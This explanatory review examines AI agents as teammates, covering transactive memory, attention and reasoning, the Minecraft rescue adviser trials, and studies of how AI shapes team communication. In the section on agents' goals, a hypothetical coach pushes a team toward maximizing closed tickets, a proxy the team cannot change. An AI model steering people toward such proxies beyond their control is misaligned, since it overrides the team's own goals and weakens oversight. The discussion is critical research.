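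The agent retrieves recent and frequent experiences more easily, so it has some of the same biases as a person. Researchers can also look up the experiences behind its choices. In earlier work, a model of this type and human observers drew similar conclusions about another agent. Nobody had yet used such a model to predict how people taking part in the task would behave, which is a harder problem that a teammate would face.

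An agent can map people's skills, workloads and moods only if they trust it enough to let it see them. Among people, trust rests on competence, integrity and benevolence, the sense that the other party cares about one's interests. Gupta and colleagues report that studies of trust in AI had focused almost entirely on competence, especially reliability. Studies found that an agent's appearance and voice shape first impressions, but that users lost trust when the agent performed worse than they expected. Researchers knew very little about how people come to believe that an agent's motives align with their own, which is the kind of trust most important to the reasoning system. People can also trust an agent too much and stop learning what their colleagues know.

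### Whose goals does an agent serve?

In their 2023 proposal, Gupta and colleagues assume that AI agents lack "higher order goal autonomy", meaning that people design agents for a purpose, so agents don't choose their ultimate ends as humans can. They call the assumption reasonable but allow that it may not hold in the future. They also point out that employees don't simply follow their own motives at work, because their goals have to fit the organization's.

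Gupta and colleagues expect agents to have goals that serve their designers, such as profit, as well as goals that serve the team. They also expect these goals to become more complex as agents learn from the people around them. An assistant will probably adapt to its user, while a coach may steer people more assertively towards the outcomes its designers want. The researchers warn that as agents get better at influencing people, collective intelligence will suffer unless people have clear ways to influence the agents' goals in return.

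Suppose the payments team gets a coach whose supplier built it to maximize the number of closed tickets. It praises quick fixes and reminds people about old requests. After some months, the team sees closing tickets as its purpose, and nobody on the team can change what the coach maximizes. Effort is high, inboxes are balanced and everyone works within their skills, so the combined indicator would be close to 1. Gupta's broader definition of work strategy includes the choice of worthwhile goals, but the formula in his simulation measures only how balanced the inboxes are. A diagnostic agent that used the formula would therefore miss the harm that the 2023 paper warns about.

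Agents have become more autonomous since 2023, and some now act in coordinated groups. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, suggests thinking of such groups as organizations, and asks what it would mean for one to have values or power, or to make a deal. This does not fit easily with the 2023 account, in which agents get their goals from their designers, because an organization's goals can differ from those of its founders. Woolley said in a 2025 podcast that AI can draw conclusions in ways its programmers may not fully understand. If so, a designer's intentions only partly predict what an agent will do.

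What an agent pursues in practice may matter more to a team than whether it has ultimate goals of its own. The reasoning system depends on knowing who values what, and a team that knew only an agent's official purpose could be badly wrong about its behavior. Other parts of the reasoning system are harder to extend to machines. Gupta's account relies on members who lose motivation and may leave for something better, and it is unclear what commitment would mean for software.

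Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, including Woolley, stay close to the 2023 position in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026). They write that AI "lacks intrinsic values" and can't bear responsibility, so people should set the goals and approve consequential decisions. In safety-critical or value-laden decisions, they would limit AI to organizing information and pointing out inconsistencies. In other decisions, they would let it take more initiative, for instance by raising alerts or prompting a group to reconsider its options. They also recognize that an agent can drift towards pursuing a measurable proxy instead of the real goal, as the ticket-closing coach does.

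Human approval lets people shape an agent's goals, as called for in the 2023 warning. But it works only if people can still tell when the agent has gone wrong. A team that has learned to value closed tickets will readily approve decisions that close more of them. Someone who has not worked with the agent every day, such as a customer or someone in another department, may be better able to notice the problem.

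In recent public statements, Woolley presents AI as a support for human teams. DeJeu and Woolley (2025), in *Woolley and Team Explore AI’s Potential for Enhancing Teams’ Collective Intelligence*, suggest that AI could maintain a team's shared knowledge, coordinate its calendars and help it negotiate priorities. They describe a project whose app helps relatives and other caregivers of an elderly person share details such as new symptoms or mood changes. They also warn that people who rely too much on AI may neglect the communication a good team needs. In a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, Woolley says AI should expand what people can "notice, remember, and reason through", while people supply context, judgement and accountability.

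### A feature of the software or of the team?

One objection to all three roles is that building a feature into an AI component does not show that the team has gained the corresponding ability. The payments team could install an agent with a complete and accurate list of who knows what, but the team's memory system would be no better than before if people didn't consult the list or didn't trust the experts it named.

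The model defines transactive memory, attention and reasoning as processes between members, so in principle a list inside a program is at most an aid to them. Woolley also proposes a suitable test for an agent, which is whether it raises a group's collective intelligence across varied tasks and improves the group's effort, strategy and use of skill. An agent could fail this test even if it had an impressive model of its teammates. Gonzalez and colleagues likewise call for measures of how a team works together as well as its accuracy, and for studies that follow teams over time.

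The process indicators can't settle the matter alone, however. Suppose an agent sends every task to the right person, and the people on the team gradually forget what their colleagues can do. Use of skill would still be close to 1, which would suggest an excellent memory system. On a fair reading of the 2023 proposal, the agent is a member of the team, so its knowledge counts as the team's knowledge. But the team would then depend on a single member for nearly all its metaknowledge.

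Researchers could tell these cases apart by taking the agent away for a day, or by replacing one of the people. If the remaining members still found the right expert, the agent had helped them build their own memory system. If work went to whoever was online, they had been relying on the agent to match tasks to experts.

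## What happened when software and AI took on these roles?

Gupta and Woolley tested coordination tools before they published the full model. In a 2018 study, they gave teams a dashboard that displayed members' knowledge and specialization, much like the directory a transactive memory system depends on. In teams small enough to manage without it, the dashboard harmed both shared cognition and performance. One plausible reason is that people in a group the size of the payments team can already see who is good at what, so a dashboard takes up their attention and adds little to what they know.

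### Prompts and live feedback

Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, tried prompting people instead. They randomly assigned 168 temporary online groups to conditions that tested four algorithm-generated digital nudges, which are small cues meant to steer behavior without forcing it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Unexpected Outcomes* (2024) describes the nudges' effectiveness as mixed. Gupta warned that even simple, well-meant tools can have unintended psychological effects and do more harm than good, but he still saw a role for nudges, particularly ones that use more sophisticated artificial social intelligence.

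Chase McDonald, Woolley and colleagues then tested whether showing teams the process indicators improved their performance, in two experiments summarized in Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* (2026). Teams of four worked on an online search-and-rescue task. In the first experiment, some teams saw live measures of their effort, use of skill and coordination strategy. They changed their behavior but performed no better overall than teams without feedback. In the second, some teams saw only the effort measure, which earlier work had linked most strongly to performance. They concentrated on effort, paid less attention to strategy, and did worse than the control teams.

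Gupta advises raising the product of the indicators, because raising one can lower another. This fits the second result well but doesn't explain why showing all three failed to help. McDonald interprets the results to mean that a measure can help diagnose teamwork without helping to improve it in the moment, and the researchers suggest well-timed pauses for reflection instead of a constant display. The experiments are evidence against showing teams their own indicators, but they didn't test Gupta's pairing of a diagnostic agent with a coach, because they had no AI coach to decide when to speak and what to say.

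### AI advisers in a Minecraft rescue

The US defense research agency DARPA funded a project that tested AI advisers on human teams. Researchers at Arizona State University ran the trials in the video game Minecraft and, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), collected data from 1,160 games. In the project's third study, teams of three played two 17-minute missions to rescue victims from a partly collapsed building. A medic could diagnose injuries, an engineer could clear rubble, and a transporter could detect victims and move them quickly. Each team had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. The AI advisers could observe everything the players did and gave advice by text message.

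Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning*, built an adviser that came close to Gupta's design. Carnegie Mellon software supplied it with running measures of each team's effort, strategy and use of skill, and with member profiles that included scores on the eye-reading test from the 2010 study. Its designers built a probabilistic model, partly by guesswork, of how these measures relate to qualities such as coordination and motivation. The adviser, which was not a language model, used this model to choose the messages most likely to improve those qualities, and it had no model of the rescue task.

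The 13 teams with this adviser had the lowest mission scores in the study and the highest collective effort. Teams in the effort-feedback experiment also focused on effort and achieved less. But the 13 teams had generally scored lower on game skills beforehand, and their adviser intervened less than any other. Teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with none, so advice may be of little help in this task.

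Some of the adviser's messages seemed to work. When it pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. When it suggested that somebody help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem eased in only 2 of 20. Before-and-after comparisons like these tend to overstate an adviser's effect, because it steps in when a problem is unusually bad and might have eased anyway. The second message's failure is therefore stronger evidence than the first message's apparent success.

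#### Information and encouragement

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, pooled the messages from the six AI advisers and sorted them by content. Teams scored higher on their second mission when a larger share of the messages they received gave information (a correlation of 0.32) or reported on the mission's progress (0.25). They scored lower when a larger share offered encouragement (-0.24). In one mission, an adviser told its team "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Encouragement made up 30% of all messages, and information only 3%.

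These correlations can't show that encouragement harmed results. The advisers favored different kinds of message and worked with different teams, so a weak team or an otherwise poor adviser could produce the same pattern. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, looked at each adviser separately, using 232 missions and 2,067 messages. They interpreted encouragement as negatively related to results for three of the six. They had only about 14 teams per adviser and used a lenient statistical threshold, so some of their findings are probably due to chance. One adviser's reminders to mark locations on the team's shared map were associated with less marking, perhaps because it sent them to teams that were neglecting the map.

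Encouragement is still worth studying because it is the advisers' most obvious attempt to do what the reasoning system does. But Mara was losing commitment because she wanted to design systems, and congratulating her on another rescue would not have changed that.

#### Did the advisers change how teams worked?

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 222 missions by 111 teams from the same study. They used the topics of each team's conversation to sort the missions into eight communication patterns, whose average scores ranged from 421 to 635. They could identify a mission's pattern 47% of the time from the first tenth of its transcript and 90% of the time from the first half. Always guessing the most common pattern would have been right 16% of the time.

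This is encouraging for diagnostic AI, which has to spot trouble before results decline. But the method predicted a pattern of conversation, not a score, and most patterns were much more common in either a team's first mission or its second, so it was partly detecting how much practice a team had had.

Teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between patterns differently from teams with no adviser, while teams with a human adviser showed no detectable difference. The AI advisers apparently changed how teams communicated, but it is unclear whether they helped. On average, teams without an adviser took the fewest steps to get from the worst pattern to the best. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues think these teams were simply better: 16 of their 28 missions fell into the three best patterns, compared with 9 of 28 for teams with the adviser that Pynadath and colleagues built.

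However, the reanalysis measured the quality of teams by how they talked during the missions, when the advisers were already at work, so bad advice could have produced the same imbalance. The game skills that Pynadath and colleagues measured beforehand are better evidence that their adviser had weaker teams to begin with. Pynadath and Gurney worked on both studies, and their adviser looks better in the reanalysis than in the mission scores. After its 80 interventions, teams moved to a better pattern 26 times (32.5%) and to a worse one 16 times (20%), the best balance of any adviser.

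*Socratic* (2025), from a separate project, reported a clearer success. It compared teams that had an AI coach with a control group on two tasks. The coached teams did better, even after a deduction for the time people spent reading and answering the coach's messages. The coach intervened only 3.9 times on average in one task and 2.3 times in the other. Restraint alone is unlikely to explain its success, since the adviser with the lowest Minecraft scores was also the most restrained. More likely, the coach succeeded because it had learned a model of how people act in the task, which the Minecraft adviser lacked. The experiment supports the idea of coach AI but did not test whether the three transactive systems explain why coaching works.

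### Memory: a colleague or a reference book?

Unlike an archive, a colleague learns what other people know, takes responsibility for new information and speaks up when it matters. To join a transactive memory system as a member, AI would have to do at least some of these things.

Hopf and colleagues addressed the question in 2024 with a framework they call transactive intelligent memory systems. According to Akgun and Toker's summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people include an AI agent in their transactive memory once it has shown that it can do a task well enough, especially when the task is complex and requires a lot of knowledge. On this view, membership depends more on what the agent can do than on whether it knows anything about its colleagues.

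Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, found a more one-sided relationship when they interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Eleven used it daily or almost daily, and they often turned to it before asking a person. They recognized its expertise but didn't fully trust it. They were usually happy with the result when they gave it text whose content they had already checked, but felt they had to verify any facts it supplied that they didn't know. They said they didn't need to do this with human colleagues. One participant described accepting a supervisor's word because the supervisor was "much, much smarter" than she was.

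The AI recognized users' expertise only temporarily and rarely took the initiative. In the model's terms, people updated their metaknowledge about the AI and decided what to give it, but the AI kept no lasting metaknowledge about them. It could rework their material and answer follow-up questions, which a reference book cannot do, but it still did less than a colleague would. Some of these limits depend on how a product stores information about its users, so they could change quickly. The interviews were also about individuals and their tools, so they show how people describe working with AI but cannot show whether a team's memory improves.

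Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye about transactive memory with generative AI. Experience with the tools was linked to critical thinking only through two habits: dividing and coordinating work with the AI, and reworking its output. This suggests that how people share work with AI matters more than how much they use it. But the researchers measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had ever reflected critically while using the AI for a task. Students who like to think of themselves as critical may also report reworking its answers. Like the interviews, the survey studied individuals rather than teams.

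#### Expertise that a team lacks

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied actual teams of intensive-care doctors and nurses, 180 people in all, working with an AI diagnostic agent in a simulated clinic. According to Akgun and Toker, teams that drew on the AI's knowledge proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more, but only if they were already high-performing. This fits the idea that a team needs its own working habits before it can use an artificial expert. The study was observational, though, so consulting the AI may have been a sign of good discussion rather than its cause.

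A field experiment gives stronger evidence that AI can supply missing expertise. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Karim Lakhani and other researchers had employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced ideas. In the payments team, an AI might similarly help Lin make a reasonable start on a database problem while Mara is busy. But a person who gets missing knowledge from an AI no longer needs to find the colleague who has it, and the experiment doesn't show that AI improves a team's knowledge of who knows what.

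#### Do people stop asking their colleagues?

If people consult AI instead of one another, they may gradually lose track of who knows what. In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI development tools. They based their questions on two parts of transactive memory theory, specialization and coordination, and also asked about common social problems in software teams, such as knowledge that only a few people hold.

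They found more consultation between colleagues where AI was used for work that depends on specialist knowledge, and more consultation was associated with less fragmented knowledge and fewer mismatches of expertise. On coordination, people who used AI reported better communication but no difference in how often they were in contact.

Annunziata and colleagues describe the helpful pattern as a "discerning use of AI", so the result may not apply to people who accept whatever a tool gives them. Everyone in the sample already used AI, so there were no non-users for comparison. Good teams may also encourage both careful use of AI and frequent conversation. The survey relied on individuals' perceptions of their teams. A person can also ask colleagues more questions while knowing less about them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI inevitably replaces consultation, though it can't rule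 out a slow loss of metaknowledge.

### Attention: bots and interruptions

Open-source software teams were working with simpler machine agents before generative AI became common. *EveryBOTy Counts* (2024) compares human-only teams with teams that included bots, across hundreds of projects. Teams with bots were more productive and communicated more, but their work was more centralized.

This result is mixed for the attention system. A bot that handles routine tasks could free people for more urgent work. But if work becomes concentrated among fewer people, they may become bottlenecks, and the researchers warn that bots could increase workload as well as productivity. The comparison measured whole teams but, like Gupta's Node.js study, found only associations. Busy or successful projects may have more reason to install bots. The comparison also doesn't show whether members knew more about what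 their colleagues were doing.

Gupta and colleagues cite an older study in which software came closer to the attention coach described in the model. It monitored team members for excessive workload or insufficient training, and its warnings prompted them to shift tasks among themselves, which is the help Mara needed on her Friday.

AI can also redirect a team's attention by speaking. In the second of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 20 teams of three or four solve a puzzle over video for 40 minutes. A voice assistant interrupted at fixed intervals with brief recorded messages. The researchers randomly varied whether its hints were helpful and whether it sounded human or robotic. Teams talked significantly more about an object just after the assistant had mentioned it than at other times. The assistant could not listen or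 adapt, so the experiment is better evidence of how interruptions affect teams than of what a capable AI teammate would do.

### Reasoning: borrowed words and shared plans

The same teams began to use the assistant's vocabulary. After it named an important part of the puzzle, the share of mentions that used its term rose by about 6 percentage points more than it did for parts the assistant had not named. When its hints were unhelpful, teams resisted its words for the central parts of the puzzle but adopted them for minor ones. Most participants did not trust the assistant much, and 77% did not consider it a member of the team. An AI can evidently influence a group that does not accept it as a teammate.

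In the other experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT 4o to answer customer complaints. The researchers instructed it to be either warm or formal, then interviewed each participant face to face without the AI. On average, an utterance contained 3.00 words that the participant had seen from the AI and 2.79 from the version shown to other participants, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The effect is small, but random assignment makes it good evidence that an AI's style can carry over into later conversation. Participants spoke individually with an interviewer, though many of the questions were about how a team should approach the work.

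Riedl and colleagues also asked the puzzle teams how much they agreed on strategy. Teams given helpful hints all reported similar agreement. With unhelpful hints, agreement was lower when the assistant sounded human and higher when it sounded robotic. Teams whose unhelpful assistant sounded human rarely said "we", while those whose unhelpful assistant sounded robotic showed the strongest signs of cohesion. The researchers suggest that people could easily treat a robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it.

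That explanation is attractive but rests on only five teams in each condition. Every team had an assistant, so there is no baseline for how well teams would have agreed without one. The test of agreement also appears to treat the 69 participants as independent. Members of the same team influence one another, so this can make a difference look more certain than it is.

The experiments fit the model's reasoning system only loosely. If an assistant kept calling the payments team's Friday fault a "rollback problem", the phrase might spread and make undoing the update seem the obvious choice before anyone had weighed it against the promise to the large client. The researchers measured the spread of words, but not whether those words changed which goal a team chose or how committed its members were to it.
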